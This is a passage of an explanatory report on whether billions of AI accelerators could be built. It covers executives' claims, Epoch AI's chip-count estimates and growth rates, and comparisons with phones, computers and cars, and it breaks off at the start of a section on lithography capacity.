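# Could the world build billions of AI accelerators, and would one per person cap AI growth?

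## What does it mean to have billions of AI accelerators, and who proposes it?

AI accelerators are processors specialised for the arithmetic that artificial-intelligence models require. They sit in data centres, often tens of thousands to a site, and do most of the computing behind services such as ChatGPT. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally made for video games. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators.

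Companies have bought tens of millions of accelerators so far. In 2025, two executives of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publicly discussed much larger numbers. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote of multiplying the company's roughly one million GPUs by a hundred, and president Greg Brockman said that every person should have one. The world has more than eight billion people, so Brockman's idea, taken literally, would require hundreds of times as many accelerators as exist.

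### The hardware

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To produce each fragment of text, the computer performs multiplications and additions using all or much of that list. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so thousands can run at the same time. A general-purpose processor uses much of its silicon to run varied instructions quickly, one after another, whereas an accelerator uses that area for simple arithmetic units that all work at once.

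Accelerator chips are made on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. The factory prints copies of the same circuit pattern across the wafer, layer by layer, then saws it into rectangles called dies. A large accelerator die measures about 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area the printing machines can expose at once, and a wafer fits little more than sixty of them.

A bare die needs memory close by, because its arithmetic units would otherwise sit idle most of the time until parameters arrived. Manufacturers therefore place stacks of very fast memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the dies and memory on a common base to make a package, the finished unit that a customer buys. In every count that follows, one accelerator means one package. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has one processor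 die in its package and the later B200 has two, so the amount of silicon in an accelerator varies between generations.

AI accelerators are used for training and inference. In training, a developer runs large amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts its parameters to improve its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The developer decides how much to spend on training, while inference grows with the number of users and how much each of them asks for, and has no set end point. OpenAI was already shifting its focus toward inference in late 2025. *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025) described the company as moving from merely building models to building the systems that run and serve them. The case for one accelerator per person rests on inference, since nobody needs a personal training run.

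### Two ways to count a billion

Counting packages can mislead because a new one may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore converts every model of chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the peak number of dense 8-bit operations that a chip can perform each second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. "8-bit" refers to a compact number format now common in both inference and training, and "dense" means without a shortcut that skips zeros. The H100 is the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

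Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s amount to about 2.3 million H100e, and one billion H100e is about 435 million TPUv7s. If a future chip were worth ten H100s, one billion H100e would be 100 million of them.

"A billion accelerators" can therefore mean a billion packages or a billion H100e, and these are very different targets. A billion packages is a manufacturing target, and it comes no closer when engineers double the speed of a chip. A billion H100e is a target for computing capacity, and a doubling of speed halves the number of packages it takes. (The work for the factories falls by less than half, because faster packages tend to hold more silicon and more memory.)

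The number of chips shipped and their total computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e) can grow at different rates even within a single quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running collection of its findings, reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before. Measured in H100e, shipments doubled to 2 million because the mix had shifted towards more powerful chips. The average TPU went from about 2.1 H100e to about 2.5, so reading the 2 million as a number of chips would overstate shipments by a factor of two and a half.

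H100e is calculated from specification sheets, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance. It leaves out how fast a chip can read its memory and exchange data with other chips, both of which matter greatly for inference. Epoch AI built an index that includes these speeds and found that capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So an H100e of recent hardware probably does more agentic inference than an H100e of older hardware, which matters here because the executives had agents in mind when they spoke of billions.

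### Stock and flow

"Billions of accelerators" could also refer to either the installed stock, meaning all accelerators in service at a given date, or annual output, meaning the number made in one year. If annual output stays constant, the stock settles at that output multiplied by the accelerators' service life in years.

If each accelerator lasts five years, keeping one billion running requires making 200 million a year, because a fifth of them wear out or become obsolete annually. Starting from nothing, factories producing at that rate would take five years to reach one billion, and every unit after that would be a replacement. The requirement would be 333 million a year if accelerators lasted three years and 125 million if they lasted eight.

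AI accelerators generally last several years, but the exact figure is disputed, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's own counts leave out retirements. This causes little error at present because shipments have grown so fast that the last two years make up a large majority of all the computing capacity ever delivered, and few of those chips have been retired yet. The error would be large for a stock that had stopped growing, because every new chip would then replace a retired one. Epoch also counts chips when they are delivered and ready for installation, so its totals include some that are not yet running in a data centre.

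### Where the billions come from

Altman's number is the smaller and less formal one. On 20 July 2025 he posted on X that OpenAI would bring "well over 1 million GPUs" online by the end of the year, and that the team "better get to work figuring out how to 100x that lol". He gave no date, cost or power supply for the larger number. The press multiplied the two numbers to get 100 million. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will own 'well over 1 million GPUs'* (2025) reproduces the post and estimates that 100 million GPUs would cost $3 trillion, assuming $30,000 each. Even taken literally, Altman's number covers only OpenAI's GPUs and excludes everyone else's accelerators.

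Brockman's came two months later, on 22 September 2025, the day OpenAI and Nvidia published a letter of intent. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, "representing millions of GPUs", and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion during the deployment (OpenAI, 2025). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later described the $100 billion as "never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026). Huang, Altman and Brockman discussed the deal on CNBC on the morning of the announcement.

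In that interview, Brockman described AI that keeps working while its user sleeps, and concluded that "you really want every person to have their own dedicated GPU", which TechRadar used as its headline. His reasoning seems to be that an always-on agent would leave no idle time for others to use the hardware, whereas someone chatting with an AI model occupies it for only a few seconds at a time. But one agent may not need a whole GPU, since a single accelerator can serve many requests at once.

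Brockman put the total at 10 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI President teases our 10-billion GPU future* interpreted this as 10 billion GPUs "or the equivalent thereof", so the figure could count either GPU packages or some unit of computing. The article also pointed out that the number exceeds the world's population of 8.2 billion. Brockman also said that the deal was for millions of GPUs and that the industry was "still three orders of magnitude off of where we need to be", a remark that TweakTown's *OpenAI and NVIDIA's new AI project requires 4-5 million GPUs* quotes at greater length. Huang had just equated the deal's 10 gigawatts with 4 or 5 million GPUs. A thousand times that is 4 or 5 billion, about half of Brockman's 10 billion. Because the two totals differ by about a factor of two, they seem to convey a rough sense of scale rather than a forecast.

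The remarks these outlets reported include no date, no account of who would pay, and no indication of how powerful a "GPU" should be. TechRadar's main complaint was about energy, but its "petawatt-scale" requirement is too high. Huang's figures imply 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, presumably including servers and cooling. Ten billion GPUs would therefore need 20 to 25 terawatts, and a petawatt is 1,000 terawatts. Nvidia did not emphasize the 10 billion figure. Its own account of the interview, Salian's *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce ‘the Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History’*, quotes Brockman without it.

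Brockman has since made clear that he was not describing a plan. In April 2026 Kim, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, asked him whether he still saw a market of 8 billion GPUs. Brockman replied that a dedicated GPU for every person was "a good baseline" and evocative precisely because the industry was not on track to build anything close to that many. He said that one per person "is not in anyone's cards" and spoke of 10 million GPUs, 50 million, or perhaps a little more.

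OpenAI's commitments fit that answer. Goldman reported that by November 2025 the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to some 30 gigawatts of capacity. At Huang's ratio, 30 gigawatts would run 12 to 15 million GPUs, or fewer if later GPUs draw more power. That is far below Altman's 100 million and around a seven-hundredth of Brockman's 10 billion. The number of people using agents is also small by this standard. In mid-2026 Brockman estimated it at only 10 or 20 million, compared with about a billion ChatGPT users, according to Big Technology's conference report, *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*.

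Both men also had a commercial interest in giving large numbers. Brockman leads OpenAI's building programme and has to persuade suppliers and lenders that demand will arrive. Huang, who sat beside him on CNBC, sells the chips. Their interests don't make the idea wrong, but the numbers aren't backed by an engineering study and have to be judged on other evidence.

### Three thresholds

Three thresholds cover the range: 100 million, based on Altman's post; one billion; and one per person. One per person means about 8.3 billion in late 2026, because Tom's Hardware's figure of 8.2 billion dates from September 2025 and the world adds roughly 70 million people a year. Each threshold can be counted in packages or in H100e. The table assumes that TPUv7 chips supply the H100e and that chips stay in service for five years.

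| Threshold | New packages a year to maintain it, if it means packages | TPUv7s needed, if it means H100e | New TPUv7s a year to maintain that stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20 million | 43 million | 9 million |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 435 million | 87 million |
| 8.3 billion (one per person) | 1.66 billion | 3.6 billion | 720 million |

TweakTown quoted Huang as saying in the CNBC interview that Nvidia shipped about 4 or 5 million GPUs in 2025. At that rate, and with the same five-year service life, Nvidia's output would sustain a stock of 20 to 25 million GPUs.

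The first question is whether the world could make, power and pay for that many accelerators, and in which of the two senses. The second is whether growth would end there. Brockman's and Huang's words suggest it would not. Brockman used the word "baseline", and on the day of the deal Huang spoke of connecting intelligence "to every application, to every use case, to every device", without mentioning people. The argument for a natural ceiling of one accelerator each, or some other fixed number, is that population is nearly fixed and a person can only use so much.

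## How many AI accelerators exist now, and how fast is the number growing?

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million AI accelerators. Their combined capacity was also about 20 million H100e, because the many chips weaker than an H100 happened to offset the newer, stronger ones. Capacity has since grown faster than the number of accelerators. By the middle of 2026 it was roughly 32 million H100e, or one H100e for about every 260 people.

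All of these figures are estimates. Most designers keep their unit sales private, so Epoch AI infers them, mainly from financial reports.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its quarterly revenue from computing products for data centres but rarely says how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue. Epoch first subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors about the sales mix, and divides each model's revenue by an average price based on press reports and analysts' estimates.

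Nvidia's revenue implies that it sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s, an updated H100 with more memory, in the fiscal year that ran from about February 2024 to January 2025. Its compute revenue that year was $102.3 billion, or about $100 billion without software and cloud. Around 13% came from the H20, a much weaker chip made for China to comply with US export rules. Another $11 billion came from the first sales of Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. That leaves about $76 billion for the H100 and H200, which sold for about $28,000 on average. Epoch's full model, which estimates sales by quarter and uses a range for each price, gives the same number of chips for calendar 2024.

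Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to check such estimates. In late 2025, Jensen Huang disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is within 3% of Huang's, but its Blackwell count is about 15% low, and Epoch has not fully explained the gap. It may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set the Blackwell price too high. The test is not fully independent, since Epoch raised its H100 prices partly to fit Huang's disclosure.

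Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting each of the two dies in a package as a GPU, so Epoch halved his number. Any comparison of Nvidia's statements with other counts has to account for this difference.

Epoch estimates the number of Google's TPUs from Broadcom's revenue and the price of each chip. It takes Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and subtracts networking products and other customers' chips, which leaves $7 to 7.5 billion from Google in 2024. To estimate the price of each TPU model, it adds up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging and applies Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a TPU that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500. Epoch estimates AMD's sales with a revenue model like the one it uses for Nvidia, and Amazon's mainly from a single disclosure by the company.

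The count of Huawei chips combines other analysts' estimates, which vary widely. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites estimates of the company's 2025 output ranging from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. The lower figure comes from the US Commerce Department and may cover only chips made entirely in China. The paper uses the higher figure because the source for that figure gave far more detail.

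### How far to trust the count

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about a third below the central estimate to about half above it. At least one estimate was off by more than its stated range. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, its main accelerator, by the end of 2025, and considered 2 to 3 million plausible. It based this largely on two data centres that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. In February 2026 Amazon reported 1.4 million.

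An error of that size matters less for the world total. Removing 1.1 million Trainium2 chips lowers the number of packages by about 5% and the capacity by slightly less. Epoch is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which accounts for about two-thirds of world capacity.

The count is somewhat too low because the database leaves out gaming GPUs, chips for self-driving cars and everything sold before 2022. It also omits some smaller designers and, at least at first, Amazon's newer Trainium3. Retired chips raise the count because they are never removed. Epoch estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years. If chips lasted three years, only those sold in 2022 would have been retired by the end of 2025, or 0.9 million packages with 0.3 million H100e of capacity. Even if owners had scrapped everything they bought before 2024, the stock would lose only about 16% of its packages and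 8% of its capacity.

### Packages and capacity, year by year

The table adds up the quarterly entries in the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's database. The last complete quarter in that edition is the third quarter of 2025.

| Period of sale | Packages (millions) | H100e (millions) | H100e per package | Packages to date (millions) | H100e to date (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
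| 2023 | 2.31 | 1.29 | 0.56 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 8.45 | 5.31 | 0.63 | 11.6 | 6.9 |
| January to September 2025 | 7.68 | 9.66 | 1.26 | 19.3 | 16.5 |

The jump from 2023 to 2024 is partly an artefact, because the data include AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024. For Nvidia and Google alone, sales rose 2.6-fold in packages and 3.1-fold in H100e that year, compared with 3.7-fold and 4.1-fold in the table. This edition of the data also predates Amazon's disclosure. Reducing the Trainium2 count to match that disclosure lowers the totals to September 2025 to roughly 18.5 million packages and 16 million H100e.

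Published totals differ mostly because they stop at different dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100e, in data that The Decoder dates to 8 January 2026. Four months later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) included all of 2025 and gave about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) also gives roughly 20 million by the fourth quarter of 2025, but that figure counts packages.

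Some of those chips were not yet running in data centres. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch considers three months a reasonable reference case but is unsure of the true lag. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year.

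The stock reached an estimated 31 to 33 million H100e by mid-2026. This estimate multiplies the stock a year earlier, 12 to 12.6 million H100e depending on the edition, by Epoch's figure of 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity. The Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) dates that growth from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. By then, Blackwell chips made up half of the world's capacity.

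Writers easily confuse packages with H100e because both totals were near 20 million at the end of 2025. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, for example, reports the total in Stanford University's AI Index 2026 as "17.1 million GPUs" in one paragraph and as the equivalent of 17.1 million H100-class chips in another. The mistake was harmless at the time, but it becomes more serious every quarter because the average new accelerator now does much more work than one H100.

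### Slower growth since 2023

In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a single exponential trend to quarterly sales since the start of 2022 and estimated that capacity was growing 3.3 times a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. By October, it was treating 2023 separately. The capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in that year and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

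The 3.3 figure therefore averages a surge and a calmer period. In the quarterly entries, sales rose from 0.09 million H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 0.53 million a year later, after ChatGPT set off a rush for the new H100. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips alone had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019. The 2.5 figure is close to that longer-term rate, which suggests that 2023 was unusual.

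Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is weak. Epoch AI says the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had not yet recorded any Rubin revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. A few days after the trend estimate, Epoch reported that Google's shipments of TPU capacity had doubled in the third quarter. That is evidence against a slowdown, though it is limited to one supplier and one quarter. A few quarters of Rubin sales should show whether growth has slowed.

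### More chips, or better chips?

In 2025 most of the growth in capacity came from more powerful packages. Designers sold 29% more packages in the first nine months than in the same months of 2024, while the capacity they sold rose 2.8-fold, so the average new package was 2.2 times as powerful as a year before. The 29% figure is the same without Amazon's numbers, which are doubtful.

Nvidia is the extreme case of computing capacity growing faster than the number of packages. Epoch estimates that it sold 1.07 million packages in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million a year later, while the capacity it sold nearly tripled. Epoch's Blackwell count runs low, so the true number of packages may have risen a little. Part of the gain in capacity came from Blackwell's two dies per package, which raised the number of dies sold by about 80%.

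Google's purchases look similar. The roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 are hardly more than the 780,000 in the table's data for the same quarter of 2025, but their capacity was about 2.5 times as large. (The two counts come from different editions of Epoch's work, so a modest rise or fall could be hiding between them.)

Growth in 2025 may be unrepresentative because Nvidia changed chip generations that year. Epoch finds that performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. If total capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the number of packages must also grow by a factor of about 1.6, since 1.6 times 1.6 is roughly 2.5. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found the same rates at the largest AI computing sites, where the number of chips and the performance of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year. Those sites may not be typical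 of the whole market. Still, 1.6 is a usable long-run rate for packages, though it looks high compared with the 29% growth in 2025.

### Extending the trend to billions

At the end of 2025 there was one accelerator for about every 415 people, whether counted in packages or in H100 equivalents (H100e). By mid-2026 there was one H100e for every 260 people. If the number of packages grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, there were about 25 million by then, or one for every 330 people.

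The next table starts from a stock of 20 million at the end of 2025 and assumes that the whole stock grows at the same rate as sales. This is reasonable while most of the stock is recent. In the year to mid-2026, the stock grew 2.6-fold, close to the 2.5-fold growth rate of sales.

| Threshold | Growth needed | Doublings | Year reached in H100e, at 2.5 times a year | Year reached in packages, at 1.6 times a year |
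|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5-fold | 2.3 | 2027 | 2029 |
| 1 billion | 50-fold | 5.6 | 2030 | 2034 |
| 8.3 billion (one per person) | 415-fold | 8.7 | 2032 | 2038 |

The number of years needed is the logarithm of the required growth divided by the logarithm of the annual growth factor. Reaching a billion H100e requires 50-fold growth, which at 2.5 times a year would take log 50 / log 2.5, or 4.3 years, until the spring of 2030.

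On these assumptions, the billion H100e of 2030 would be in about 150 million packages, each equivalent to nearly seven H100s on average. The number of packages would reach a billion four years later, and together they would provide around 40 billion H100e, about five for every person alive. The world would have one H100's worth of computing per person six years before it had one physical chip per person.

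The news article *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, applies the nine-month doubling time for computing capacity to a count of chips. It starts from 20 million chips and arrives at about 200 million by the end of 2028. If the number of packages instead grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, the 20 million of late 2025 would become about 80 million by then. Capacity, growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, would exceed 300 million H100e.

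Small changes in the growth rate shift the dates considerably. At the 3.3 times a year that Epoch reported in January 2026, the world would have reached a billion H100e in 2029 and one per person around the start of 2031. The revised trend alone delays one per person by more than a year and a half. The dates for packages are even less certain. About 10 million packages were sold in 2025, and if annual sales kept growing by 29%, the world would reach a billion packages in about 2038 and one per person in about 2046, even if no chip ever wore out.

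Chip retirements hardly matter today, but they would matter a great deal if growth slowed. When sales grow by a constant factor each year, the share of all chips ever sold that are more than five years old is one divided by that factor to the fifth power. This share is 1% when the factor is 2.5, about 10% when it is 1.6, and over a quarter when it is 1.3. Slower growth therefore delays the thresholds both because fewer new chips are made and because a larger share of old ones must be replaced.

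This calculation extends past growth without giving a reason for sales to keep growing, so it is not a forecast. It assumes that every doubling is equally easy, but the doubling that followed the end of 2025 took 20 million more H100e, while the last one before 8.3 billion would take more than 4 billion. Money is one limit. Epoch expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output, and saw no guarantee that it would keep growing rapidly afterwards.

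If sales instead stayed at 2025's level of 10 million packages a year and each package lasted five years, the stock would level off at 50 million, half the lowest threshold. Reaching one package per person in 2038 would require about 3 billion new packages that year, roughly 300 times the number sold in 2025.

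## How do accelerators compare with phones, computers and cars as mass products?

Three billion accelerators a year would be more than double the world's output of smartphones. Keeping a billion packages in service would take only about 200 million new ones a year, a sixth of the number of phones shipped. Industry can clearly make things in such numbers, but phones are small and cheap, and an accelerator is closer to a car in price and energy use.

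### The four products in numbers

The market research firm IDC (2026) counted 1.26 billion smartphones shipped in 2025, and Omdia, another such firm, counted 1.25 billion, according to ICT Business' *Global Smartphone Market Grew 2 Percent in 2025*. Figures for personal computers differ more. Omdia gives 279 million for 2025, while IDC's December 2026 forecast, reported in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), implies about 296 million.

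Estimates of smartphones in use depend on whether they count people or subscriptions. About 4.6 billion people, or 56% of the world, went online through their own smartphone at the end of 2025, according to figures from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, cited in Newsbeast's *Mobile internet*. *Smartphone market* (2026), a page from the Swiss telecoms regulator ComCom, cites a count of more than 7.4 billion smartphone subscriptions by the network supplier Ericsson. Many people have two subscriptions, so the number of phones is probably near 5 billion, or about four years of shipments.

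| Product | Shipped a year | In use | Per person | Typical price | Average power draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 1.26 billion (2025) | about 5 billion (end of 2025) | 0.6 | $455 (2025), $586 (2026) | under 1 W |
| Personal computers | 280–300 million (2025) | about 1.5 billion | 0.2 | $600–1,000 | 5–30 W |
| Cars, vans and trucks | about 90 million (2024) | about 1.5 billion | 0.2 | about $30,000 | about 1 kW, as fuel |
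| AI accelerators (packages) | 10 million (2025) | 20 million (end of 2025) | 0.002 | $28,000 (H100 and H200, 2024) | up to 1.7 kW (H100, all-in) |

The figures for vehicles, and for the prices and power of computers, are round numbers. The figure for the stock of computers is based on each one lasting five or six years.

Vehicle makers sell about nine times as many units as accelerator designers do, at a similar price, so buyers already spend roughly $2.7 trillion a year on a product this expensive. The world has more than a billion vehicles only because each one lasts about 17 years. If accelerators sold in the same numbers as vehicles but lasted five years, the stock would level off at 450 million packages.

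An accelerator also uses a similar amount of energy to a car. A petrol car that burns 1,000 litres a year uses about 9,000 kilowatt-hours, which averages 1 kilowatt over the year, including the many hours it is parked. Accelerators run day and night. The H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it needs up to 1,700 watts once servers, networking and cooling are included.

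### What one unit takes

The next table compares a phone with a mid-range gaming GPU and two accelerators. The phone figures are rough averages, and the others are based on published specifications. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from its memory each second.

| | Phone | Gaming GPU (RTX 3060 or 4060) | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor silicon (mm²) | 100 | 160–280 | 810 | 1,600 |
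| Memory (GB) | 8 | 8–12 | 80 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 60 | 270–360 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| 8-bit operations (trillion per second) | 10 | 100–120 | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Power at full load (W) | 5 | 115–170 | 700 | 1,000 |

The two dies of a B200 have the same total area as 16 phone processors, but they take up as much of a wafer as about 20, because larger rectangles leave more unused space at the edge of a round wafer. A wafer fits about 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each, but only about 65 B200 dies of 800 square millimetres each.

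At that rate, the 1.26 billion phones of 2025 contained as much processor silicon as 63 million B200s. But 533 million of those phones cost under $200, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026), and most of these use processors from older production lines. Excluding them leaves enough silicon for about 37 million B200s. Defects would lower both numbers, because a large die is more likely than a small one to contain a flaw, although designers can often switch off the damaged part and sell the rest.

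Maintaining a billion packages the size of the B200 would take as much silicon each year as 4 billion phone processors, more than three times what phones use now. Maintaining one package per person would take 26 times what phones use now. The 10 million accelerators sold in 2025 used at most a sixth as much silicon as that year's phones, even if every package had two large dies.

The ratio is likely to get worse because packages are growing. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Nvidia could hardly make its dies any larger, so with Blackwell it began joining several dies in one package.

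Comparing memory gives a similar result. At 8 gigabytes each, the phones of 2025 contained about 10 billion gigabytes of working memory, the same amount as 56 million B200s. But the two kinds of memory are not interchangeable, because an accelerator's HBM is harder to make.

Accelerators differ from phones most in how much power they use. A phone battery stores roughly 19 watt-hours, so a phone that needs one full charge a day draws less than 1 watt on average. All 5 billion phones together draw less than 5 gigawatts, enough to run about 3 million H100s with their servers and cooling.

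### How phones and computers reached a billion

The world had about 20 million mobile phone subscriptions in the early 1990s and passed a billion in 2002. That is 50-fold growth in about ten years, or 1.5-fold a year. Smartphones took about eight years to make the same jump, from the mid-2000s to 2012. Personal computers took more than twenty years, from the mid-1980s to about 2008, and have never reached two billion.

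If the number of accelerator packages grew 1.6-fold a year, it would go from 20 million to a billion in a little over eight years, about as fast as smartphones did. But smartphones had an easier start, because most buyers already owned a mobile phone and paid for a connection. Ordinary mobile phones are probably a fairer comparison, because they needed new networks just as accelerators need new data centres.

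Smartphones continued to spread after 2012. Ericsson (2021) counted more than 5.5 billion new smartphone subscriptions over ten years, and GSMA (2023) reported in October 2023 that 54% of the world's people owned a smartphone. Yearly shipments changed much less, staying between 1 and 1.5 billion since they passed a billion in 2013. Most of the phones shipped now replace older ones. IDC expects shipments of 953 million in 2027, the first total below a billion since 2012.

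Low prices made much of this spread possible. More than 40% of the smartphones shipped in 2025 cost less than $200, and 173 million cost less than $100, according to IDC (2026). Price also keeps many people offline. GSMA (2026) estimates that 3.1 billion people live within reach of mobile broadband but do not use it, and its surveys in poorer countries found handset cost to be the biggest barrier. An entry-level smartphone could have been affordable for almost 1.6 billion more people at $30, or about 2.2 billion more at $20, according to GSMA figures in ITWeb's *AI boom threatens smartphone affordability*.

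Phone prices rose in 2026 and shipments fell. Memory had become much more expensive, largely because AI data centres were buying so much of it. IDC expects the average phone price for 2026 to be 29% higher than in 2025 and shipments to be 14% lower. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported a 22% fall in the third quarter alone. Shipments of cheap phones fell most, and IDC expects only about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027. The fall was partly due to manufacturers dropping cheap models that no longer made money, not just to buyers' reluctance. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects shipments to fall 6% in 2027, half the decline IDC expects.

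Unlike phones, accelerators have not become cheaper. Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that release prices doubled about every five years. Performance in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.4 years, so each year a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before. A billion H100e therefore becomes cheaper with time, as phones did, but a billion packages become more expensive unless designers start making smaller ones.

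It also helped phones and computers spread that each buyer spent a few hundred dollars and plugged the device in at home, so no company had to finance billions of them or secure the electricity to run them. AI and cloud companies buy accelerators by the hundred thousand, house and power them, and only then try to earn the money back from users.

### The AI processors people already own

Recent phones and laptops already contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a small part of the main processor that does the same kind of arithmetic as an accelerator. Hundreds of millions of gaming GPUs have similar circuits. If every chip with such circuits counted as an AI accelerator, the world total would have passed one billion units years ago. Counting only processors built for data centres excludes these chips, but doesn't measure how much computing they could provide.

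The table below gives a rough estimate in H100e, based on assumed numbers of devices and average speeds.

| Devices | Number in use | 8-bit operations each (trillion per second) | Combined capacity (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 5 billion | 10 | 25 |
| Computers with an NPU | 300 million | 20 | 3 |
| Gaming GPUs | 300 million | 100 | 15 |
| Total | | | 43 |

On paper, consumer devices have about as much computing capacity as the world's data centres, which had the equivalent of 31 to 33 million H100s in mid-2026. The consumer total could easily be wrong by a factor of two, mainly because phones vary so much. The newest expensive models exceed 30 trillion operations per second, while many cheap ones reach only a few trillion.

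Such totals depend heavily on which operations are counted. In 2023, The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* roughly compared that year's expected H100 shipments with the existing public cloud. The new chips had about half the cloud's capacity in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for precision, and about eight times its capacity in the shorter formats used for AI. The article left out phones and home computers because pooling them would probably be too difficult and their users may not agree to it.

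For language models, memory is the first obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. Six B200s can hold it, but it would fill the entire memory of 125 phones. The phones would also have to exchange intermediate results for every fragment of text. H100s in the same server can exchange 900 gigabytes per second, several hundred thousand times what a phone can upload over a typical mobile connection. Volunteer projects such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins on home computers, work because they divide the problem into pieces that need little communication.

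A phone can run a small model on its own, but generating text uses very little of the phone's rated computing speed. For each fragment of text, the phone must read every parameter from memory, and it does only one multiplication and one addition with each. At 60 gigabytes per second and one byte per parameter, the memory supplies enough data for 0.12 trillion operations per second, about 1% of what the average NPU in the table could do. Reading a long prompt uses the NPU better because the phone can process many words at once. An H100 generating text for one person would also leave most of its computing capacity idle, but in a data centre it can read each parameter once and use it for many people's requests, which a phone with one owner can't do.

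Phones also sit idle for most of the day, but that spare time is hard to use. Running at 5 watts drains a full battery in less than four hours, and few owners would accept a hot phone and an empty battery to run someone else's computation. Charging overnight solves the battery problem but not the heat or the slow connection.

Gaming GPUs are the most plausible substitute, and enthusiasts run models on them at home. Their memory is cheaper than HBM but has less bandwidth, and most cards have too little of it for a large model. They also need more electricity for the same work. Matching the arithmetic of one H100 takes about 16 RTX 4060s, which draw roughly 1,900 watts at full load, compared with the H100's 700.

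## How many accelerators could the chip factories make?

By the early 2030s, the world's chip factories could probably supply the equivalent of a billion Nvidia H100s (H100e). But making a billion packages the size of Nvidia's newest would take several times as much machinery as is likely to exist by then. The scarce machines are lithography tools, which print circuits onto wafers. The most advanced chips need tools that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it expects to deliver about 65 in 2026.

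### From exposure to package

To print one layer of a chip, a factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and projects a pattern onto it. Other machines then add or remove material following the pattern. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia, Google, Apple and others, does this about 70 times to each wafer on its 3 nm process. ("3 nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation, not a measurement.) About 20 of the 70 layers are fine enough to need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and older deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools print the rest.

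The number of accelerators that one EUV tool can make in a year follows from four quantities:

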